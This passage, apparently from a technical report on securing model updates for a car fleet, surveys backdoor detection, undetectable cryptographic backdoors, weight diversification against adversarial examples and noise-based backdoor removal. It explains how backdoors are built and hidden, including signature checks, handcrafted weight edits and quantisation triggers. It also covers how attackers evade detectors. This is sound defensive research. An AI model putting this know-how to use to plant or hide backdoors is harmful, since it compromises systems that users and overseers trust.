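One of the researchers' test models had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts on varied subjects, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though none of its prompts expressed that obsession. The ranking would have given a good clue to a tester who knew nothing about the backdoor.

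This works because the trigger has a meaning, and prompts with related meanings also raise the score. No prompts are related in this way to an arbitrary string of characters, so testers can't expect the method to help them find one. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights. Each audit requires a short training run and a person to interpret the ranking. A producer testing its own update could use the previous version as the reference, as long as that version is clean.

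Haselhorst and colleagues also tried training the Harry Potter model to evade the test. In one variant, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where a tester reading only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, which is enough for an attacker who can make many attempts. The researchers concluded that an attacker can't evade the test without sacrificing the backdoor, but this result doesn't support so strong a claim. They call this part of their work preliminary and warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

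An alarm doesn't prove that an update is harmful, either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that switch a model's output from English to French or German. Features of the model's internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language.

### Tests by outsiders

The largest independent evaluation of backdoor detectors is TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on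 large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful, but it takes more computation.

In a round on language models, the four best detectors ranked every poisoned model above every clean one. The testers then tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. The sample was small, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

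BAIT, a scanner that searches for the backdoor's output, earned one of the four perfect scores. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it found 77% of the backdoors in Llama 3.1 and 43% of those in the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. They had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, but detectors in TrojAI also tended to do worse on models from other rounds.

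Searches for backdoors can also raise false alarms on clean models. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and the result can resemble a backdoor. In object-detection models, a search can find a patch that fools a clean model more than half the time, although nobody planted a backdoor. The car manufacturer may still want to hold back such an update, since an attacker could print the patch on a sticker.

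Attackers who know the test, or merely train their models in an unusual way, can evade detection much more often than those in a standard benchmark. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), a change in training settings cut one detector's accuracy on a dataset from 100% to 0%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for poisoned adapters that was developed with a benchmark of 13,300 adapters but was ineffective against a later attack.

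Testers can fail to find a backdoor's trigger even when they already know the harmful action it causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues had this knowledge when they searched models for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even better detectors can't close these gaps for some backdoors, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. In their setting, the attacker is whoever trains the model. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper has two main results, which differ in how much the tester can see.

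In the black-box result, the tester can try any inputs but can't look inside the model. The attacker takes an ordinary classifier and adds a signature check to it.

1. The classifier treats part of each input, for instance the least significant bits of a picture, as a possible digital signature on the rest.
2. It checks this signature with the attacker's public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives its ordinary answer.

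The attacker can sign any picture with the private key. A tester who found even one picture that the altered and original classifiers label differently would have forged a signature, which is infeasible. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

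So no practical number of test inputs can prove that a model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors. Someone who examines the weights might still recognise the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it. But the check may be small, since some signature schemes fit into a network of only four layers.

In the white-box result, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only a few simple kinds of network. The main one has a single hidden layer with random weights *g*ᵢ and offsets *b*ᵢ, which training leaves alone. Training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ:

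*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

The attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. They draw the *g*ᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret key *k*, chosen so that *g*ᵢ·*k* is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of each cosine, their sum, and therefore the answer.

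Anyone trying to tell these random numbers from honestly generated ones would have to solve lattice problems, which are also the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network relies on how hard it is to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

This result rules out a method of detecting backdoors by inspecting weights that works on every model. It is not known whether the result applies to the networks people actually use, because ordinary training later changes all the random starting weights and might destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. Anyone who sees one input before and after the alteration can also obtain the key by subtracting one from the other, a practical weakness that the signature backdoor lacks.

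A customer can block the white-box attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying the training run, perhaps with spot checks like AFTUNE's. Data contributors can't use this attack because they don't control the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet this strict definition of undetectable. The theorems are therefore compatible with Microsoft's scanner finding 41 of 47 backdoors, because they concern the best a hostile trainer could do, and most known attacks fall far short of that. They also don't rule out removing a backdoor without detecting it, which *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows is possible for certain tasks.

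### What a 1% false-positive rate means

Because most updates are clean, even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than real ones. Let *p* be the share of updates that are poisoned, *s* the share of poisoned updates that the test flags, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of clean updates that it flags. The share of flagged updates that are really poisoned is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

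The table applies this to 100,000 updates and a test that catches 90% of the poisoned ones and flags 1% of the clean ones.

| Poisoned updates | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged updates that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

How much a 1% false-alarm rate matters depends on how many updates the tester has to check. Testing each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories once would produce more than 32,000 false alarms. A car manufacturer that releases one update a month would have one about every eight years and could investigate it thoroughly.

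An alarm can be worth acting on even when it is probably false. In the earlier example, a backdoored update caused 25,200 misread stop signs in two weeks. An 8% chance of that means about 2,000 expected misreadings, which easily justifies delaying an improvement in snow recognition for a few days.

Running a second test on flagged updates can help separate real alarms from false ones. In the row with 100 poisoned updates, an independent test with the same error rates would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed alarms would be real. But it would also clear nine poisoned updates that the first test had caught. Two tests are also rarely independent, since a natural flaw that resembles a backdoor may set off both.

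To be 95% confident that a test's false-positive rate is below 1%, a tester needs to run it on about 300 clean models with no false alarms. Microsoft's study included 13 clean models.

These tests don't change the model, so they don't affect its accuracy on clean inputs. However, they take time and reject some good updates. One TrojAI round allowed ten minutes per model, while several older scanners needed 50 hours on average. Delays and mistaken rejections both keep the fleet on the old version, which is most harmful when the update was meant to replace a model with a known backdoor.

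## Giving each copy different parameters

An acceptance test produces one decision for the whole fleet, so anything harmful it misses reaches all 100,000 cars. Diversification aims to make a failure affect fewer cars by giving the copies different parameters. The copies still do the same task but make their mistakes on different inputs.

Most research on giving each copy of a model different parameters concerns adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. These exploit weaknesses that arise naturally rather than through a poisoned update. For example, an attacker who finds an adversarial example by experimenting on their own car can use it against every car that runs an identical copy of the model.

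### The monoculture argument

The case for diversity comes from ordinary software. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that the dominance of Windows had turned the world's computers into a monoculture, like farmland planted with a single crop. Worms such as Slammer spread fast because nearly every computer had the same flaws, so their writers had to guess very little about the next target. A spare machine helps when the first breaks down by chance, but a worm that can infect one can infect the other. Geer later wrote, in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, that Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" in this sense, at a workshop in 1997.

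Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make it more resistant to viruses and worms, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Unlike rearranging a program in memory, changing a model's weights usually changes what it computes, so diversifying models can reduce their accuracy.

The 2026 version of the argument concerns distillation, training one model on another's outputs. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. In their main tests, an attack was a string of text that made models comply with a harmful request.

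| Average number of attacks needed | Eight models from five developers | Six models, five of them Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 5.41 | 3.26 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 4.07 | 3.07 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs | 3.82 | 1.73 |

A better search might find strings that break more models at once, so the true numbers could be lower. In a third group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. This suggests that the models came to share more weaknesses in addition to becoming individually weaker.

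### Do different weights mean different weaknesses?

Diversification works only if models with different weights also have different weaknesses. The simplest test is to train the same kind of model twice on the same data with different random numbers, craft adversarial examples against one, and try them on the other. Song, Yan and Tan (2021) ran this test in *DeepMTD* with German traffic signs, and only 7.2% of the examples also fooled the second model. The figure was 17.3% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects.

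These attacks changed each picture as little as possible, so the altered picture lies just across the boundary between two labels. A second model's boundary may be in a slightly different place, but a larger change can carry the picture past both. In Song and colleagues' tests, the examples fooled the second model more often as the changes grew. In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) had already found that adding a little random noise to a trained model's weights raised its accuracy on adversarial examples by as much as 74.2%, but that no defence held up against an attacker who could change the pictures by any amount.

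Some attacks carry over to a new model almost completely, even when they change the input only slightly. Song and colleagues also built a universal perturbation, a faint pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. They designed it against one traffic-sign model, which it fooled 38% of the time, and it fooled a new model 37% of the time.

Varying the random starting weights also seems to provide less diversity than varying the design. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared groups of classifiers for handwritten digits. When changes to the pictures were tightly limited, the group with several architectures and training methods required substantially more attacks than the group whose members differed only in their starting weights.

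### Training every copy separately

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that training one image classifier took about 3,800 seconds on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. At that rate, a single processor would need 12 years to train 100,000 different copies for one update.

The manufacturer could get most of the benefit for far less by training 100 models and giving each to 1,000 cars. The attacker's car would then share its weights with about 1% of the fleet. If attacks replicate 7% of the time between separately trained models, the average replication rate across the fleet is

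0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 7% ≈ 8%

Training would take 106 hours of processor time. With only ten models, the average would be about 16%. But most developers of large language models could not carry out even ten pretraining runs.

Some researchers train a set of models together and penalise them for sharing weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues point out that the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of models. Of the two experiments they cite, one used two models and the other used six.

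### Adding noise and retraining

It takes less computation to copy one trained model, add different random noise to each copy's weights, and retrain each copy briefly to recover the lost accuracy. DeepMTD and Morphence both do this as part of a moving-target defence, which keeps changing a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date.

In DeepMTD, each car makes its own models.

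1. Take the factory model. To every weight in a weight matrix *M*, add a random number between *w* × min(*M*) and *w* × max(*M*), where *w* sets the strength of the noise, for instance 0.2.
2. Retrain on the original training data until accuracy on held-out pictures has stopped rising for five passes through the data.
3. Repeat this to get 20 models.
4. Show every new picture to all 20 and use the most common answer. If they disagree too much, treat the picture as a possible attack and, where possible, ask the driver.

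Retraining on traffic signs took 12 or 13 passes through the data, compared with 22 for training from scratch. Making all 20 models took about 45 minutes on a small embedded computer, and Song and colleagues suggest that an electric car could do it while charging overnight. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 97%, equal to or slightly above the factory model's. The main drawback is having to run up to 20 models for each picture. Running them one after another and stopping once the answer is clear enough cuts the time by up to a factor of five.

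With stronger noise (*w* = 0.5), DeepMTD gave the right answer for 98% of traffic-sign examples crafted against the factory model. A better-prepared attacker can make 20 noisy models, as the car does, and craft examples that fool many of them at once. These examples fooled a single new traffic-sign model 51% of the time, compared with 7% for the simpler attack. With a human checking suspicious pictures and false alarms on about 2% of clean pictures, the share of attacks stopped fell from 98.9% for the simpler attack to 72% for the stronger one. Training all the car's models from scratch raised that share to 99%, with 4% false alarms.

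The stronger attack requires the training data, but DeepMTD stores that data in every car. Under this design, the manufacturer also never tests the weights that the cars use and can't check them against a single reference hash, so each car would have to run its own acceptance test.

Morphence is meant for a model that answers queries on a server. In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) add noise to the model's parameters from a Laplace distribution, which produces mostly small changes and a few large ones. They then retrain each noisy model on pictures shifted or rotated differently, and also train some of the models on adversarial examples. A detector sends suspicious inputs to the adversarially trained models and other inputs to the rest. In the tests, the server replaced its whole pool of ten models after every 1,000 queries.

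On CIFAR-10, the original model's accuracy was 83.6%. Morphence-2.0 reached 83.3% with a tolerant detector and 79.4% with a stricter one, but the stricter setting raised accuracy under PGD, a strong attack, from 10.1% to 52.0%.

Much of this protection came from the hardened models and the detector. Without hardening, 78–86% of successful attacks on one CIFAR-10 model also worked on its siblings, and 84–95% did if the siblings had all been retrained on the same pictures. Replacing the pool helped little, since about 79% of the attacks that had worked on the first pool still worked on later ones. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, only about 13% still worked after the pool was replaced.

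These rates are far higher than the 7–17% that Song and colleagues found between separately trained models. The attacks also differed, and those used against Morphence could change the pictures more, so the common parent may not explain the whole gap. Still, the rates show that a model with new weights can keep most of the old weaknesses.

### Rewriting a finished model

Zhang and colleagues' method, parameter rewriting, needs no training. The producer adds a small calculation to the finished model, controlled by a secret random number that differs for each copy.

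The attacker is assumed to be fairly weak. They can query their own copy about a million times but see only the label it returns, not the scores or the weights, and they get only one or a few chances to show a picture to the victim's copy. For these assumptions to hold in cars, protected hardware has to hide the weights from the owner.

A classifier gives every label a score, the scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score wins. The permutation method adds a shuffled version of the scores to the original ones:

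copyᵢ(*x*) = [*M*(*x*) + α πᵢ(*M*(*x*))] / ‖*M*(*x*) + α πᵢ(*M*(*x*))‖₁

Here *M*(*x*) is the original model's list of scores for picture *x*, πᵢ shuffles the list in an order that depends on copy *i*'s secret number, and α sets the weight of the shuffled list. The bottom line makes the scores add up to 1 again. In effect, each label's score includes part of the score of another, secretly assigned label.

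Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign so that the original model scores it 0.6 for "stop" and 0.4 for "give way". With α = 0.8, two cars with different shuffles would compute these scores before rescaling.

| | Stop | Speed limit | Give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | **0.60** | 0 | 0.40 |
| Car A: partners are speed limit, give way, stop | 0.60 | 0.32 | **0.88** |
| Car B: partners are give way, stop, speed limit | **0.92** | 0.48 | 0.40 |

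Car A reads "give way" and car B reads "stop", so the attack works on the first and not on the second.

Clean pictures usually keep their label because the original model gives that label a very high score. If the score is *p*, no other label can get more than (1 − *p*) + 0.8*p* after the shuffle, which is less than *p* whenever *p* is above 5/6. The same bound applies to altered pictures, so if the original model gives one a wrong label with a score above 5/6, every copy will also mislabel it, whatever the shuffle. The attacks in the experiments looked for the smallest change that worked, so they did not need to reach such a high score.

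A classifier with *n* labels allows *n*! shuffles. That is plenty for 43 traffic signs, but a classifier with two labels has only two. There is also less variety for any one sign than *n*! suggests, because about one car in 43, or 2,300 in the fleet, would pair "stop" with the same label.

The attractor method adds scores that come from the picture itself:

copyᵢ(*x*) = [*M*(*x*) + *R*ᵢ(*x*)] / ‖*M*(*x*) + *R*ᵢ(*x*)‖₁

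The function *R*ᵢ compares the picture with secret random patterns. In the simpler version, called spread spectrum, each label *j* has one pattern **m**ⱼ, and the label's extra score is *A*(*x* · **m**ⱼ). Here *A* is a constant, and *x* · **m**ⱼ is found by multiplying each pixel by the matching number in the pattern and adding up the results.

The better version borrows a technique from digital watermarking called quantization index modulation (QIM). Each label has several patterns. The model computes *y*ₕ = *x* · **m**ⱼₕ for each pattern *h*, and then

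*e*ⱼ = Σₕ αₕ |*y*ₕ + δ/2 − δ × round(*y*ₕ/δ + 1/2)|

This is a weighted sum of the distances from each *y*ₕ to the nearest of a row of points spaced δ apart. If δ is 1, the points are at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, so a *y*ₕ of 3.4 is 0.1 from the nearest one. The smaller the total, the higher the label's extra score.

As an attacker gradually changes a picture, each distance repeatedly rises and falls, which adds small, steep bumps and holes to the smooth surface of the original scores. An attacker who follows the steepest slope ends up in a nearby hole. Other copies have holes in different places, so the same picture usually doesn't fool them.

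### Results for parameter rewriting

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks that need only the labels a model returns: the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA. They made ten copies from each of ten original models, which gave 900 pairs of attacker and victim for each rewriting method.

| Traffic signs | Clean accuracy | Replication: boundary | Replication: HopSkipJump | Replication: GeoDA |
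|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 95.8% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Permutation | 95.1% | 7.9% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Attractors, spread spectrum | 95.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Attractors, QIM | 95.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| QIM and separate training | – | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Replication: boundary | Replication: HopSkipJump | Replication: GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
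| Separate training | 96.3% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% |
| Permutation | 94.0% | 22.7% | 34.0% | 20.5% |
| Attractors, spread spectrum | 94.3% | 40.1% | 47.7% | 39.1% |
| Attractors, QIM | 94.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| QIM and separate training | – | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The QIM method did better than separate training in five of the six comparisons and slightly worse in the sixth, against GeoDA on traffic signs. It added 2 kilobytes to each copy and 0.4 milliseconds to a running time of 3.5 milliseconds. The permutation method added almost no computation but gave less protection.

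Rewriting did little to protect the copy the attacker was working on, where most attacks still succeeded more than 94% of the time. The exception was the boundary attack on QIM copies, which succeeded 79.5% of the time on traffic signs and 59.1% on CIFAR-10.

In the car fleet, at a replication rate of 0.5%, an altered sign that fools the attacker's car would fool about 500 others on average. At 8.4%, it would fool 8,400.

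These rates are averages, and very different situations could produce the same average. A rate of 0.5% could mean that every altered sign fools 500 cars, or that one sign in 200 fools the whole fleet and the rest fool only the attacker's own car. In the second case, an attacker with a second car could test the signs on it and keep the ones that work on both.

An attacker can also put up many different signs. If each sign fools a random selection of cars, the share of the fleet that misreads at least one of *k* signs is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*, where *r* is the replication rate. Among cars that pass 50 such signs, 22% would misread at least one at a replication rate of 0.5%, and 99% would at a rate of 8.4%.

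Even a small drop in accuracy adds up, because it applies every day, with or without an attack. If each car reads 100 signs a day, a drop of 0.5 percentage points means 50,000 more misread signs a day across the fleet. The true drop on traffic signs may be smaller or larger than 0.5 points, because the ten original models differed from one another by more than that. On CIFAR-10, the drop was 1.8 points.

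### Attackers who combine several copies

An attacker who buys several cars can look for images that fool all of them. Zhang and colleagues simulated this using separately trained models with QIM attractors added, and assumed the attackers had extracted the full details of their copies. The attackers averaged the copies' outputs, crafted adversarial examples against the average, and kept only those that fooled each copy individually. As the attackers got more copies, these examples fooled another copy more often, and the protection from the attractors shrank roughly linearly.

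Averaging helps the attackers because the attractors differ between copies and partly cancel out. In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found that for most pictures, the attractors were the part of a copy that the attacks changed most. For pictures near the boundary between two labels, it was more often the original model.

They therefore gave the attractors more weight for pictures near a boundary, where attacks tend to bypass them, and for pictures far from any boundary, where the top label leads by enough that stronger attractors won't change the answer. This weight changes as the attacker alters a picture, so the attacker's search also has to keep adjusting to it. Against the adaptive version, the success rate levelled off at about 15%, even when the attackers combined many copies. At that rate, an altered sign would fool 15,000 cars in a fleet of 100,000, though the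 experiments did not use traffic signs from a real fleet.

### Gmail's malware detector

Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify an attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that they could make Magika misidentify a file in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the file. With Gmail's permission, they sent themselves a malicious PDF that got past the scanners, although they also had to remove its file extension.

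The researchers then tested whether Gmail could protect itself by using a privately retrained version of the model. In a test that ignored file-format rules, attackers who could change ten bytes succeeded 90% of the time when they had the exact weights, but 35% of the time when they had only a model trained with different random numbers.

But attackers can train more substitute models and look for changes that fool all of them. Adding one model helped noticeably, and with enough models the attack became nearly as effective as with the real weights. Using different architectures and keeping secret which bytes the model reads also hindered attackers, but training more substitutes again raised their success. All of these models learned the same task from similar data, so they tend to share weaknesses that an attacker with similar data can find.

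Gmail now uses a defence that scrambles the model's input with a secret key. The scrambling is one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. It takes less than a microsecond per file. One round had little effect on accuracy, but more rounds lowered accuracy significantly. Attackers who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. An attacker can still succeed by stealing the key and weights, by making a very large number of queries, or sometimes by changing many bytes at random.

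Google needs only one secret model on its own servers, but a carmaker that wanted a different key in each car would still have to train a separate model for each key. Nasr and colleagues also doubt that the method would work as well on harder tasks, where scrambling could destroy subtle patterns that the model needs.

### A backdoor in the common parent

All these experiments started with clean models and tested inputs that an attacker had crafted against one copy or a few. They do not show that a backdoor in the common parent disappears when the copies get different parameters.

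A backdoor would probably survive in copies with different parameters. Separately trained models can all learn the same backdoor if they share the poisoned data, as models of different sizes did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Parameter rewriting keeps the original model inside every copy. If a backdoored parent gives a stickered stop sign a score above 5/6 for "speed limit", the permutation method with α = 0.8 leaves that answer unchanged in all 100,000 cars. Noise in the weights could in principle damage the backdoor, but it would have to do so without ruining the rest of the model.

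## Whether random perturbation removes a shared backdoor

To try to damage a backdoor that all 100,000 copies would otherwise inherit, the manufacturer can add random noise to every weight of the finished model:

*w*′ = *w* + σε

Here *w* is a trained weight, σ sets the strength of the noise, and ε is a random number drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The manufacturer can use the same random numbers for the whole fleet or new ones for each car.

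### Two curves

Let *C*(σ) be the clean accuracy at noise level σ, and *B*(σ) the attack success rate. The noise works if some σ meets both of these conditions:

*C*(σ) ≥ *C*(0) − *d* and *B*(σ) ≤ *b*

The manufacturer chooses *d*, the drop in accuracy it can accept, and *b*, the attack success rate it can tolerate. The table shows invented figures for two backdoors in the same classifier.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Attack success, fragile backdoor | Attack success, sturdy backdoor |
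|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 45% | 99% |
| 0.003 | 96% | 3% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 2% | 35% |

If the manufacturer accepts a one-point drop in accuracy and a 5% attack success rate, σ = 0.003 removes the fragile backdoor. No value of σ works for the sturdy one, because the classifier becomes useless long before the backdoor fails. The manufacturer doesn't know the trigger, so it can't draw the attack curves and has to choose σ from the accuracy column alone.

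A backdoor in a classifier can withstand random noise better than the classifier's ordinary behaviour does. The last layer computes each label's score by multiplying the activations *h* from the previous layer by that label's weights and adding up the results. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight changes the gap between two labels' scores by a random amount with standard deviation √2 × σ‖*h*‖. Suppose the gap's change has a standard deviation of 2. If "stop" leads "speed limit" by 4 on an ordinary stop sign, the noise reverses the order 2.3% of the time. The attacker can choose how large a lead a sticker gives "speed limit", and if that lead is 10, the noise reverses the order about three times in ten million.

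### Noise as large as the gap between two models

In an early test with very strong noise, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, 2020) put a white block in the corner of 10% of the training images, gave those images a false label, and trained two backdoored models on the resulting data. They then added noise to each weight in both models, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two models' values for that weight.

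The table compares the noisy models with two repair methods that need clean images, both of which used 2,500. One is ordinary fine-tuning. The other, path connection, trains a curve of models that runs from the first backdoored model to the second. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Images and network | Noise | Fine-tuning | Path connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 21–24% / 91–97% | 84% / 1.5% | 88% / 1.1% |
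| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10–12% / 95–97% | 85% / 0.7% | 87% / 0.6% |
| House numbers, VGG | 16–22% / 62–79% | 93% / 11% | 95% / 2% |
| House numbers, ResNet | 11–13% / 42–51% | 96% / 14% | 96% / 2.5% |

Zhao and colleagues also made 1,000 noisy versions of one backdoored model. These tended to have low accuracy and high attack success, so the researchers concluded that a defender is unlikely to find a good model by chance.

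The experiment is weaker evidence against noise than it looks. It tested only one noise level, which was high enough to damage the model, so a much smaller σ might have worked. Some of the high attack rates may also have little to do with the trigger. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so a ruined model that gave every picture the attacker's label would score 10% on clean accuracy and 100% on attack success. The ResNet result is close to this.

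The success of path connection is more informative. A point on the curve has the weights

(1 − *t*)² *w*₁ + 2*t*(1 − *t*) θ + *t*² *w*₂

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two backdoored models, *t* runs from 0 to 1, and θ is a third set of weights, trained on the clean images so that models along the curve classify well. At *t* = 0.1, the point used for VGG on CIFAR-10, the first backdoored model still contributes 81% of the mixture, θ contributes 18% and the second backdoored model 1%. A change in the right direction therefore removed the backdoor and kept the accuracy. A model has millions of weights and so an enormous number of possible directions, and random noise is unlikely to hit on a good one.

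Path connection also worked when the attacker had prepared both models with this defence in mind. With 2,500 clean images, accuracy was 90% and the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time. However, the defender needs clean data. In the original VGG test on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 63% with only 50 images.

### Backdoors built to withstand noise

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) tested a range of noise levels against an attacker who expects noise. The attacker edits the weights of a trained model directly, without poisoning any data. The edits make neurons that the model hardly needs respond strongly to the trigger, and connect them to the label the attacker wants.

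The researchers raised the noise level σ from 0.01 to 5.0, repeated each test five times, and recorded the attack success rate once accuracy had dropped by 5%. The success rate was never below 98% across 15 combinations of network, dataset and trigger. Clipping extreme weights to a maximum size left it at 86% or more at the same drop in accuracy.

Hong and colleagues explain that their attacker makes large changes to a few weights while keeping each one within the normal range for its layer. They accept that noise can remove backdoors made of many tiny changes. Whether noise works therefore depends on how the attacker built the backdoor, and an attacker who expects noise can test a model against it before releasing it.

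Editing weights by hand used to take expertise. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) gave five general-purpose language models a small network's weights and a description of the desired backdoor. All five returned weights containing it. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded on the study's two other networks.

### Backdoors that wake when a model is rounded

Noise has done much better against quantisation backdoors, which stay dormant until someone rounds the weights to fewer bits. Rounding turns both 10.8 and 11.2 into 11, so an attacker can adjust the exact weights without changing the rounded ones. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), the attacker first trains an ordinary backdoored model, then retrains it to hide the backdoor at full precision while keeping it in the rounded version. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the trigger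 worked 0.7% of the time before rounding and 99.5% afterwards, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.6%.

Ma and colleagues added noise to two such models before rounding them and found that attack success fell, rose and then fell again as the noise increased.

| Noise | Attack success after rounding | Clean accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Falls | Almost unchanged | Rounded weights move by about one step, for example from 54 to 53 or 55, which is enough to break the backdoor |
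| Moderate | Rises again | Almost unchanged | The noise cancels the second round of training, so the original backdoor returns |
| Large | Falls again | Falls | The noise damages the whole model |

Adding noise has been recommended as a defence that takes little compute and no further training. But it works only within a certain range of noise, and accuracy doesn't show whether a user has hit that range, because it can look the same outside it. With moderate noise, the backdoor began to work even in the full-precision model, where it had been dormant. Adding noise could therefore activate a backdoor in a fleet of models whose weights are never rounded.

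Later tests on language models confirm that the right amount of noise can work. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes an attack that made Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, write insecure code after its weights were rounded to eight bits. Without noise, 98.0% of its code was secure at full precision and 18.5% after rounding. Noise with σ = 0.0001 raised the share of secure code after rounding only to 32.6%. At σ = 0.001 the gap disappeared and the model kept its scores on general tests. The paper warns that noise may have effects that these tests don't measure.

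The best σ varies from model to model. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which attacks the quantisation methods used in GGUF files, reports values of about 0.001 for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and 0.0001 for a Llama model with 8 billion. The researchers had made the backdoors themselves, so they could find these values by measuring the attack at each noise level, but a user with a suspicious download can't do that.

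Quantisation backdoors also work in agents. In *AGENTQ* (2026), an agent behaved normally when the server ran the model's weights at 16 bits, but carried out the attack when the server rounded them to 4 bits on loading. The file on disk was identical in both cases, so its hash would match too. The paper offers no fix, but suggests running the model at full precision and at every rounding setting in use, and investigating any difference in behaviour.

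### Voting and targeted edits

A defender can also run many noisy versions of a model and combine their outputs by vote, as CRFL does with its final weights. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this to language models that classify text, adding noise to the weights and randomly changing the input. The results were fairly stable with 10 to 80 voting models and σ from 0.005 upwards, but at 0.04 the noise noticeably damaged the model. This range is far above the values that worked for quantisation backdoors, though the models and attacks were different, and the effect of a given σ depends on how large a model's weights are.

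Like DeepMTD, voting has the drawback that every car would have to run many models on each picture. It also wouldn't help against a handcrafted backdoor that survives in nearly every noisy version of the model.

Some of the newest research replaces random noise with targeted edits. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) looks for the direction in which a trigger shifts a language model's activations and edits the weights to remove it. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a targeted repair for quantisation backdoors. Targeted editing fits the lesson from path connection that the direction of a change matters more than its size. However, all copies can share the same repaired weights, so this approach cleans an update without making the copies different from one another.

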